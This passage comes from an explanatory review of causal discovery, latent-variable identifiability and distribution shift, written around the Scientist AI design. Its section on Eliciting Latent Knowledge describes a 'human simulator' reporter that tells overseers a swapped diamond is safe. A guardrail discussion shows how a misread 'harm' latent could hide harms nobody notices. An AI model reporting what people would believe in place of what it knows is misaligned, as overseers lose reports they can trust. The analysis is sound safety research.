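Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compare 18 methods on a wider range of simulations. Of their 1,200 SCMs, 1,000 are random, 100 describe practical processes such as how households respond to wildfire smoke, and 100 contain scientific equations. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds, and 1 is perfect. These are average scores without experimental data:

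| Method | Random SCMs | Practical processes | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| DAGMA | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GIES (greedy search over equivalence classes) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Arrow (pretrained) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| AVICI (pretrained) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
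| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

NOTEARS scores no better than regression in a random order, although on the random SCMs it makes about half as many errors in total because it draws fewer wrong arrows. Many of the mechanisms are nonlinear, so missing variance clues can't fully explain its score. In a separate test with 30 variables, increasing the data from 100 to 10,000 records barely changed the scores of NOTEARS and DAGMA, while FoundCause's rose from 0.43 to 0.66.

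Li and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained networks did well only on the kinds of simulation they had trained on. FoundCause scored about 60% higher than the average of four graph-search methods, both on the types of graph, mechanism and noise in its documented training and on other types, so it had learned more than how to recognize the types in that training. Variety in training seems to matter. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an early network, CSIvA, generalized poorly to unfamiliar causal structures and that more varied training could improve this.

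But types of simulation that differ in other ways can share the same variance or correlation clues. To find out how much FoundCause relies on these clues, researchers would have to remove them while keeping everything else the same, as Ormaniec and colleagues did for AVICI. FoundCause scored only 0.21 on real datasets, so its success in simulations doesn't guarantee success on real data.

A network can also learn about causes without being trained to output graphs. TabPFN learns to predict missing values in tables generated by simulated SCMs. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a small added decoder could extract causal graphs from TabPFN's internal representations, and that these graphs were more accurate than those produced by several traditional algorithms. This supports the idea in the 2026 Scientist AI design that the Predictor could store causal knowledge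 in its weights. However, that knowledge could also include a simulator's accidental patterns.

### What synthetic training data can teach a Scientist AI

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues would train its inference machine on synthetic data. Its world model would generate those data from theories that already fit real observations, whereas a benchmark simulator usually draws its models at random. Real observations would therefore correct many unrealistic patterns. They couldn't correct a pattern that only affects the choice between theories that fit equally well, such as the three graphs for the standardized chain, because the prior decides between those.

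A prior that favours short programs contains a mild form of the equal-noise assumption. In the original chain, a program for the true graph can use the number 1 for both weights and all three noise variances. The reversed chain needs weights of 2/3 and 1/2 and noise variances of 3, 2/3 and 1/2, so its program is probably longer. This preference is easier to defend than NOTEARS's loss because it favours the true direction only when the numbers match. Changing the units of X would add a conversion factor to the program but wouldn't reverse the arrow.

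Developers can test for accidental preferences by training each network on a different simulator and then giving all the networks the same real dataset. If one network is 73% confident that X causes Y and another is 50% confident, the difference comes from their training, not the data.

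## Identifying latent causes

FCI can show that two recorded variables have a hidden common cause, but it can't identify that cause. A Scientist AI has to do so, because many of the things it should reason about, such as whether a claim is true, aren't recorded as variables in any dataset. The usual view in statistics is that data can't determine hidden variables without further assumptions.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a parameter that no amount of data can identify. A program draws a Gaussian random number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is the same for a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6.

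### Why mixtures hide their sources

Suppose a school gives its pupils two tests, and the scores are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. One psychologist thinks that a verbal ability produces the first score and a spatial ability the second. Another thinks that the latent variables are general ability, G, and a tilt towards spatial tasks, D:

- first score = (G − D)/√2
- second score = (G + D)/√2

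In one theory, a pupil who scores 1 on both tests has a verbal ability of 1 and a spatial ability of 1. In the other, the same pupil has a general ability G of 1.41 and a tilt D of 0. G and D are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, because a round cloud of points stays round when we rotate it by 45 degrees. Rotating by any other angle gives another pair of abilities that fits the scores perfectly.

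More tests don't help if each one adds another latent ability. With ten tests and ten abilities, the theory has 100 weights, but Gaussian data provide only 55 variances and covariances to determine them.

If the latents are not Gaussian and the mixing is linear, independent component analysis, the method behind LiNGAM, finds the right latents. It does not determine their order, signs or scale, but this is usually harmless.

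With nonlinear mixing, even non-Gaussian latents are not identifiable. We can stretch any two independent latents so that each becomes Gaussian, then rotate every point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The results are still independent Gaussians, and undoing the stretching gives two new latents with the original distributions. Different rules for choosing the angle give different pairs of latents, and for each pair, some mixing function produces the same data. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem has infinitely many solutions. Francesco Locatello and co-authors proved a similar result in 2019 for neural networks trained to find separate factors in unlabelled data.

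The same percentile trick that makes an equation fit in either causal direction also makes it easy to construct independent components. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this works even if the true sources were dependent, so finding independent components is not evidence of having found the causes.

### What restores identifiability

An auxiliary variable can help if it changes the latents' distributions but not the way they produce the data. Suppose the psychologists test a second school, where verbal ability still has variance 1 but spatial ability has variance 4. G and D have a correlation of 0.6 there, while verbal and spatial ability are independent in both schools. A researcher who requires independent latents in every school can therefore reject G and D.

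In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and co-authors extended this idea to nonlinear mixing with the identifiable variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to encode data as a few latent numbers and reconstruct the data from them. The identifiable version assumes that the latents are independent given the auxiliary variable and that their distributions vary enough with it. For n Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change, this requires at least 2n + 1 suitably different values of the auxiliary variable. Unlimited data then determine the latents, except for their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one. In a time series, the time or the recent past can serve as the auxiliary variable. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that methods of this family have successfully separated audio sources and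 analysed neural signals.

An AI can also identify the right latents when only a few of them change at a time. Suppose it sees pairs of photographs of a cup on a rectangular table, and the cup moves parallel to one of the table's sides between the two photographs in each pair. Only one latent changes if the latents are the cup's positions along the two sides, but both change if they are its positions along the diagonals. A method that prefers the fewest changes will therefore choose the positions along the sides.

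A learner with several views of the same scene, such as a camera image and a light meter reading, can identify the group of latents that affect all the views, but may not be able to separate the latents within that group.

Interventions can identify latents that cause one another, which a method that requires independence would get wrong. Simon Buchholz and co-authors proved a theorem of this kind in 2023. It assumes:

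1. The latents follow a linear SCM with Gaussian noise and no loops.
2. A smooth function turns the latents into observations. It adds no noise, and different latent values always produce different observations.
3. The data come from the undisturbed system and, for every latent, from an environment in which someone intervened on that latent alone. Each intervention cuts the latent off from its causes and changes its mechanism.

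Unlimited data are then enough to identify all the latents, up to their order and scale, and the causal graph that connects them, even without a record of which latent each intervention affected.

The reason is easiest to see for a latent z that has no causes. Suppose z normally has mean 0 and variance 1, and an intervention raises the mean to 2. Each image then has one probability density with the intervention and another without it. The function that makes images from latents distorts both densities equally, so it cancels out when we divide the first by the second, and the logarithm of the ratio is 2z − 2. A neural network that learns to tell which environment an image came from in effect estimates this logarithm, so it reveals z even when the function is unknown. For a latent with causes, the ratio also depends on those causes, and the method has to combine several environments.

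### A test with lamps and polarizers

Causal representation learning aims to recover causally related latents from raw data such as images. Researchers usually test its methods on simulated data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. Five settings determine the image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. A computer chose the settings, so the researchers knew the true latents.

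The task looks easy. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the lamp settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to a simple function of the angle between them. Reflections at the edge of the image reveal the individual angles. Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on labelled examples, and it could reliably recover all five settings from an image.

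They tested one method from each of three families. Contrastive CRL, the method of Buchholz and co-authors, received 10,000 images from each of six environments. CITRIS learns from sequences labeled with which latent was changed at each step. Multiview CRL looks for what different sets of measurements have in common. They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to separate the effects of real noise from other problems.

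| Measure | Ideal | Real data | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: correlation of latents with true settings | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² between each latent and its own setting | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between a latent and a wrong setting | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Contrastive CRL returned very different graphs on the real images depending on its random starting point. It succeeded with the simulator, which suggests that noise in the real images caused the inconsistency. The theorem assumes noise-free observations, and noise makes it harder to detect which latent an intervention has changed.

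Multiview CRL recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover either filter angle from the camera and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading was almost exactly proportional to the angle. The network that processed the images did not learn to extract the angles, although a network with the same architecture had done so when trained on labels.

CITRIS and Multiview CRL did about as badly on the simulator as on the device, so real-world noise can't be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues tried many training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but could not rule out that other architectures or more data would have helped. The test also covers only the step from latents to observations. The researchers themselves programmed the causal relations between the device's settings, so the results don't show whether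 real latents follow the SCMs that the theorems assume.

The network with labels succeeded where the methods without labels failed, so the images contained the information. The methods without labels had no guidance on which features to extract. The Scientist AI's designers hope to supply that guidance through language.

### Truth as a latent cause

In the light tunnel, a person decides what a latent represents after a method finds it. Latents in the 2026 Scientist AI design are named from the start. For example, whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must propose a latent named "X is true".

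How strongly a set of records supports X depends on how the records were produced. Suppose ten sources assert X, and each is right 80% of the time. One source alone multiplies the odds of X by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the sources are independent, all ten multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. But if nine of them copied the tenth, the ten together multiply the odds by only 4.

| What the sources do | How they are related | Odds for X |
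|---|---|---|
| All ten assert X | Independent | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| All ten assert X | Copies of one source | 4 to 1 |
| All ten assert X | 1% prior chance of copying | About 57 to 1 |
| All ten assert X | 50% prior chance of copying | About 4.5 to 1 |
| Eight assert X, two deny it | Independent | 4,096 to 1 |

Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from unanimous sources, because unanimity is also evidence of copying. Ten independent sources would all agree only about one time in nine, while ten copies always would. Two dissenters show that the ten are not all copies, so an eight-to-two split can be stronger evidence for X than unanimity. A Scientist AI that counted assertions without modelling who copied whom could be far too confident.

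The system would also have to learn how reliable its sources are. Suppose two equally reliable, independent sources agree on 68% of a long list of claims. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.68 if a is 0.8 or 0.2. A world in which the sources are usually right therefore fits the records exactly as well as one in which they are usually wrong and every truth value is reversed. Direct measurements or a prior belief that people are right more often than not can settle this.

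A more serious problem is that the sources may agree because they reflect a shared belief. If each source reports the prevailing opinion correctly 80% of the time, any two will again agree on 68% of claims, however often that opinion is wrong. The agreement rates determine how closely the sources follow a common latent cause, but not whether that cause is the truth.

Bengio and colleagues assume that factual causes will come to dominate the posterior, and they call this assumption "factual latent dominance". They argue that one fact can economically explain many assertions, and that facts cause beliefs, which cause assertions. These are good arguments against a model that leaves each assertion unexplained, but weaker ones against a model with a latent for what most people believe, because that latent can also explain many assertions at once. Beliefs are properties of the world too, so the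 assumption could hold as written even if beliefs explained most of the assertions. Once the system knows what people believe, their assertions may give it no further information about X.

Facts have effects that don't depend on what people believe. Doctors long believed that stress caused most stomach ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was a major cause. Throughout that time, the bacterium affected biopsies and how patients responded to antibiotics, regardless of what doctors wrote. A system with records of these effects needs a latent variable for the real cause. It has much less evidence for judging claims when testimony is the only data available.

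### Whether compression fixes the meaning

Even if the system has separate latents for truth and belief, the one named "X is true" must represent whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues expect what they call semantic anchoring to ensure this. The same words name the latent and appear in people's claims, so using one representation for both compresses the data best. The latent must also fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A latent with a different, hidden meaning would fit worse or take more bits to describe.

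Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examined a closely related hope and found ways in which it could fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence. The training could produce either of two reporters:

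- A direct translator works out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and says that.

Both give the same answers in training. They differ if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the labels better.

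A penalty for complexity can favour either the direct translator or the human simulator, depending on the predictor. The human simulator needs a model of how people think, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator needs only to locate a few concepts, but this can become harder as the predictor grows more sophisticated. Suppose a model of human judgment takes 10 million bits. Translation might take 1 million bits if the predictor represents objects much as people do, and 100 million if it represents only atoms. The penalty would then favour the direct translator in the first case and the human simulator in the second. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with atoms isn't very realistic, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

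Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalizing computation time, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Another option is to compare answers across cases. If tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the obvious case looks suspicious. A bad reporter could learn to look consistent, though Christiano and colleagues consider their argument for this far from conclusive.

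The Scientist AI design avoids part of the problem. A mistaken claim enters its data only as a communication act, so training doesn't directly reward the system for repeating the mistake. The latents also contribute to the system's predictions during training, unlike a reporter that developers attach afterwards. But people could verify the records that enter the data as facts, so those records cover few of the cases in which people would be fooled. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem, since the network could contain information that never appears in its verbal explanations.

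One proposal is to test the meaning of latents with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. A latent that meant "informed people would believe X" could pass many of these tests, because people who believe a claim usually also accept its translation and reject its negation. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says he can't completely rule out that a latent's meaning drifts, and suggests checking it against an ordinary language model's understanding. This check would catch many strange meanings, but it may miss a drift from "X is true" to "informed people would believe X", because an ordinary model learns from what people write. Developers could instead add raw measurements that refute a popular claim. The probability of the claim should then fall, while the probability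 that people would assert it stays high.

The difference matters most for the guardrail. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of causing harm that nobody would notice. If "this action causes harm" has its intended meaning, the system should output a probability of 30%. If it means that people would conclude the action caused harm, the probability is close to zero. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty about which meaning is correct. With equal weight on both meanings, the probability would be about 15%, which is still enough for a cautious guardrail to block the action.

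If the system has settled on the wrong meaning, there is a second defence, which is the argument that a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors and that these are rare among possible Predictors. But one misreading of "harm" could produce wrong answers in all the cases where people would be fooled, and those errors would be coordinated without any hidden goal. Because they would share a single cause, the argument could not treat them as independent accidents and would have to show that the misreading itself is unlikely.

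### When two models' latents correspond

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's latents must be present in another model, even if the two models represent the world differently. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that two conditions hold:

- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
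- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that model's latent.

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent also satisfies a third condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Molecular motions in two distant parts of the gas are almost independent given the temperature (mediation), and either part is enough to measure the temperature accurately (redundancy).

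Redundancy is sufficient because both observations contain the value of Alice's latent. Bob's latent has to account for everything the observations share, so it must contain that value too. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since nothing in X₁ remains unknown once we know X₁. Alice's latent can then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

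The theorem has an approximate version. If mediation holds exactly and each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the statements of two groups, each made up of ten independent sources who are right 80% of the time. If the claim starts at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, either group's statements reduce that to about 0.065 bits on average. Any model that makes the same predictions and has a latent that explains why the groups agree must therefore have a latent that leaves at most about 0.13 bits of uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

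Suppose instead that all twenty sources repeat a prevailing belief, which is right 80% of the time. The belief is then an exact natural latent, because either group reveals it completely and it explains all the agreement between them. The truth is not a natural latent, because knowing it doesn't make the groups independent, and either group leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem therefore guarantees that Bob's model contains the prevailing belief, but doesn't guarantee that it contains the truth.

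If X₁ and X₂ are instead measurements from two separate laboratories, each accurate enough to settle the question, and nothing else connects their results, then the truth is a natural latent. Developers of a Scientist AI can use this to judge which factual latents have a firm basis in the data. A claim that several independent measurements could each settle has a much firmer basis than one supported by witnesses who may all have read the same book, however many witnesses there are.

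Even then, the theorem doesn't show which of the system's variables carries the information. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents. A Predictor could represent the truth of a claim X in its weights and still use the words "X is true" for something else.

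## Whether causal models hold up when the data change

Bengio wants a Scientist AI to prefer causal hypotheses partly because he expects them to survive distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. A change in circumstances alters only a few mechanisms.
2. The mechanism of the target, the variable to predict, stays the same.
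3. The predictor uses all of the target's direct causes and no other variables.

If premises 2 and 3 hold, the target's probabilities given its direct causes are the same in the new data as in the old, so the predictor remains valid. Premise 1 only makes premise 2 more likely. Modularity allows one mechanism to change without the others, but it doesn't determine which will change. The training data must also cover the values the causes take in the new data. A curve fitted to patients aged 20 to 60 may be wrong at 80 even if the mechanism is the same at every age.

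### One cause and one effect

Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z, with Y = X + N and Z = Y + M. All the variables are Gaussian with mean 0. X and N have variance 1, and M has variance 0.25. We want to predict Y. The best prediction from X alone is X itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from X and Z together is 0.2X + 0.8Z, with an error of 0.2, because Z is an accurate measurement of Y.

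The table shows the results of applying both formulas, unchanged, to new data. The last column shows the error of a system that has the whole SCM, knows which equation changed and how, and recalculates its prediction.

| Change in the new data | 0.2X + 0.8Z | X alone | Whole SCM, change known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The variance of M rises to 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z no longer depends on Y | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
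| The sign flips: Z = −Y + M | 5.96 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The sign flips: Y = −X + N | 0.36 | 5 | 0.2 |

The error with X alone is 1 as long as the equation for Y stays the same. The error of the other formula is 0.04 + 0.64v when M has variance v, so it has no upper limit. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the general result that if the features include every direct cause of the target, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the features.

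But most changes are milder than the worst case. The variance of M would have to rise above 1.5, six times its original value, before X alone became the better predictor. The guarantee also fails if the target's own mechanism changes. The last row shows such a change, and the formula that uses Z still works well there.

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) shows the same trade-off in a lung cancer case study. Models that used smoking, diet and lung volume predicted slightly better in a second observational study than models that used only smoking and diet. In a randomized trial, the models without lung volume, which is a collider, predicted better.

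The last column matters most for a Scientist AI, because a system with an SCM can predict from effects as well as direct causes. Z can be ignored only when it carries no information about Y. The difficulty is finding out what changed. Suppose the system has new values of X and Z, but not of Y, and the correlation between X and Z has gone from 0.67 to −0.67. Either sign flip in the table would produce these same data, and each changes only one mechanism. If Z's equation flipped, the best prediction is 0.2X − 0.8Z. If Y's equation flipped, it is the negative of that, −0.2X + 0.8Z. The error is 0.2 if the system assumes the right flip and 7.4 if it assumes the wrong one. A system that gave the two flips equal probability would predict 0, with an error of 2, and would at least report how uncertain it was.

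### Learning which features are stable

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction, which uses stability across environments to find a target's causes. The method tests every subset of the features on data from several environments. It keeps a subset if the target's distribution given those features is the same in all environments, and it returns the features common to all the subsets it kept.

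Suppose the second environment in the example flips Z's sign and gives X a variance of 4. The method rejects the empty subset because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. It rejects Z alone and the pair X and Z because the weight on Z changes sign. The only subset that passes is X alone, so the method returns X. If the variance of X had stayed at 1, the empty subset would have passed too, and the method would have returned nothing. This conservative rule limits how often the method wrongly names a cause, provided that no environment changes the target's mechanism and no hidden variable confounds the target.

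Testing every subset of 20 features takes more than a million tests, and testing subsets of an image's pixels makes little sense. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and co-authors proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a network to compute its own features from the raw input. IRM minimizes the total error over the training environments, on the condition that the same final classifier is the best possible for those features in every environment. In the example, the best weights on X and Z are 0.2 and 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 and −0.8 in the other, so no single pair is best in both. With X alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments, which satisfies the condition. But if Z's equation is the same in all the training environments, Z satisfies the condition too, and the network will predict badly if the equation later flips.

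IRM has done poorly in benchmarks. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind on image datasets, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. According to *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), most methods, including IRM, perform about as well as ordinary training on the WILDS benchmark, although the paper's new method did better on almost all the datasets. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues found that on tabular data IRM averaged 64.9% accuracy in new environments, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary neural network. They averaged over random training settings, so careful tuning might change the gap.

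Stable features have helped prediction where the interventions were strong. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), the task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of ten others. When the test data came from an intervention on a gene that did not cause the target, a predictor that used only an invariant subset of the ten genes made less severe mistakes than one fitted to the pooled data.

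### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help under the shifts found in ordinary datasets. They used 16 classification tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics, with each dataset divided into domains. They trained models on some domains and measured their accuracy on those domains and on one the models had not seen.

They used existing research to sort each task's features into groups. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger "arguably causal" group also included features that might be causes, or that both affect the target and are affected by it. In the diabetes task, where the domains were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features, such as education and former smoking, were causal. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, were arguably causal. Six more,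 such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within statistical error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone. Five tasks had features that were probably effects of the target, which correspond to Z. Adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

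The automatic methods didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks, and FCI in one of 14. The PC algorithm found them in four of 14, but one of the causes it identified for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

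The researchers may have labelled some features wrongly, so they repeated the comparison after adding or removing one feature at a time, and also tried 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill the question tested, which is clearly a cause of the answer.

The causal models often used very few features, such as five out of 7,491 for predicting hospital deaths. The comparison is therefore partly between models with more information and models with less, although this also happens in practice when people keep only the features they are sure are causes.

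Nastl and Hardt take their results as evidence that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in such data, not as a refutation of the theory. They also explain why using all the features can work. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best prediction for a given combination is the same in every domain.

### Causes missing from the data

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the datasets in which the causal models had done worst. Many features labelled causal, such as race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while many non-causal features had a stable relation to it. A simulation in the paper reproduced the pattern of the X, Y and Z example. Using all features was better when nothing changed, and using only the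 cause was better when the effect of the other features changed sign.

They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. A third possibility is that the target's mechanism differs between domains. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but improved them much less in California.

Reddy and colleagues' argument concerns hidden confounding, which the invented hospital can illustrate with its original recovery rates. Suppose the severity column is missing, and the doctors begin to treat 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the reverse of what they did before. The mechanism for recovery is unchanged, and treatment is still one of its causes. Yet the recovery rate among treated patients rises from 58% to 82%, so a predictor that uses only treatment is now off by 24 percentage points for them.

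Suppose the files also record fever, which occurs in 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Fever has no effect on recovery, but it is a clue to the missing cause. The recovery rate rises from 51% to 62% among treated patients with a fever, and from 78% to 89% among those without one. Adding fever as a variable cuts the error from 24 percentage points to 11.

In tests on real data, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate in new domains when they used only causal features, 76.7% when they also used arguably causal ones, and 77.0% when they used all features. For an ordinary neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from features that may be causes, which suggests that the short list of clear causes left out too much.

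Reddy and colleagues' more formal evidence is weaker. They estimate how much the relation between features and outcome varies across environments, and for seven of eight datasets they get values of about 2, although the true value can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. They also derive a formula that limits what a predictor can reveal about the outcome to what its features reveal within each environment. The argument from missing causes doesn't need this formula, which fails if the hidden cause is always 1 in one environment and always 0 in the other, and both the feature and the outcome copy it. Nothing then varies within each environment, so the feature reveals nothing there, but it predicts the outcome perfectly across the pooled data.

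### What a robust decision-maker must know

A causal model can help a system to cope with shifts, but other kinds of knowledge might do as well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that they can't if the shifts are varied enough. In their setting, an agent sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, the utility. Guessing a label counts as a decision. The theorem assumes the following:

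- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends.
- The best policy depends on how probable the environment's states are.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent knows what shift has occurred and chooses the best policy after every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing or flipping it, and a mixture picks one of several interventions at random.

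For almost all such tasks, the agent's policies and the utility function then determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. If the agent never loses more than a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows.

The proof uses the points where the agent changes its guess to work out causal probabilities. In the two-coin example, suppose the agent scores 1 for guessing Y correctly. We can see its guesses but not the coins, and we want to find p, the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. We tell the agent that someone will set X to 1 and, with probability 1 − q, will also set Y to 0. Y is then 1 with probability qp, so as q rises, the agent should switch from guessing 0 to guessing 1 when qp passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.556, p must be 0.5 / 0.556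 ≈ 0.9, as in the model X → Y. Under Y → X, p would be 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to switch before q reached 1.

If the agent may lose up to 0.05 points, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58, and our estimate of p could be anything from 0.86 to 0.95. We can estimate the other probabilities in the same way, using other mixtures.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that act repeatedly. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other, and its rules don't change. The agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

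√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a transition with P = 0.5, an error of at most 0.1 requires goals of 51 steps. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the same error bound requires 101 steps. The proof again uses either-or choices. For example, one can ask the agent to make an event happen either at most k times in n attempts or more than k times, and find the k at which its choice changes.

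The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, we cannot derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its immediate goal, not how likely that action is to succeed.

In both theorems, the agent knows which task or environment it faces. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that must infer this from experience. If two environments require different actions at a state that every good policy is likely to reach, the agent's memory on reaching that state must differ between them. The closer the agent is to optimal, the less the two sets of memories can overlap. If the memory also contains enough information to predict the values of suitable test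 goals, one can decode from it approximately how each action changes the state. Yamin and colleagues also describe Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 extension of Richens and Everitt's theorem to decisions that do affect the environment.

### What the theorems imply for a system that only predicts

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers classification and regression, so it applies to prediction. For the Scientist AI's Predictor, though, part of the conclusion is nearly true by definition, because a system that correctly answers every question about the effects of interventions must have causal knowledge in some form. It is less obvious that good predictions of a single target are enough to reveal the hidden variables behind it.

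The theorem also implies that if the training data fit X → Y and Y → X equally well, no architecture or training method can guarantee good predictions after every intervention. It does not imply that training for accuracy will produce a causal model, or that a system needs one to handle the shifts that actually occur. Each of the 16 tasks involved a particular change of domain, which is much narrower than the full range of interventions that the theorem requires.

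The 2025 theorem concerns agents that pursue goals over many steps, so it doesn't apply to a system that never acts. It shows that competence at such goals implies a world model, and gives no reason to think that having a world model leads to having goals. But Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function defined on its variables. Someone could therefore build a capable agent around an accurate Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rule this out.

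### Future events with past mechanisms

The 2026 Scientist AI design applies the invariance argument to time. The past variables are the candidate causal models, the statements in the data and anything that could have caused those statements. All other variables, including the forecasts the system releases, are future variables. The design requires that for every future variable y, there is a past variable y′ with an identical mechanism. Bengio and colleagues justify this by the constancy of causal laws, such as those of physics. One match per future variable is enough to meet the requirement, but in their comment on it they describe every future variable as sharing its mechanism with every past one. Taken literally, that would mean the world has only one mechanism.

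Hospital routines can change even if the laws of physics don't. Suppose doctors start treating mild cases first because of a new guideline. The mechanism for treatment seems to have changed, which the requirement doesn't allow unless some past variable already worked in the new way. A model can meet the requirement by making the guideline a parent of treatment at all times, so that the mechanism stays the same and only its input changes. But if every past record comes from before the guideline, the data don't show how the mechanism works when the guideline is in force, so the prior determines what the model predicts.

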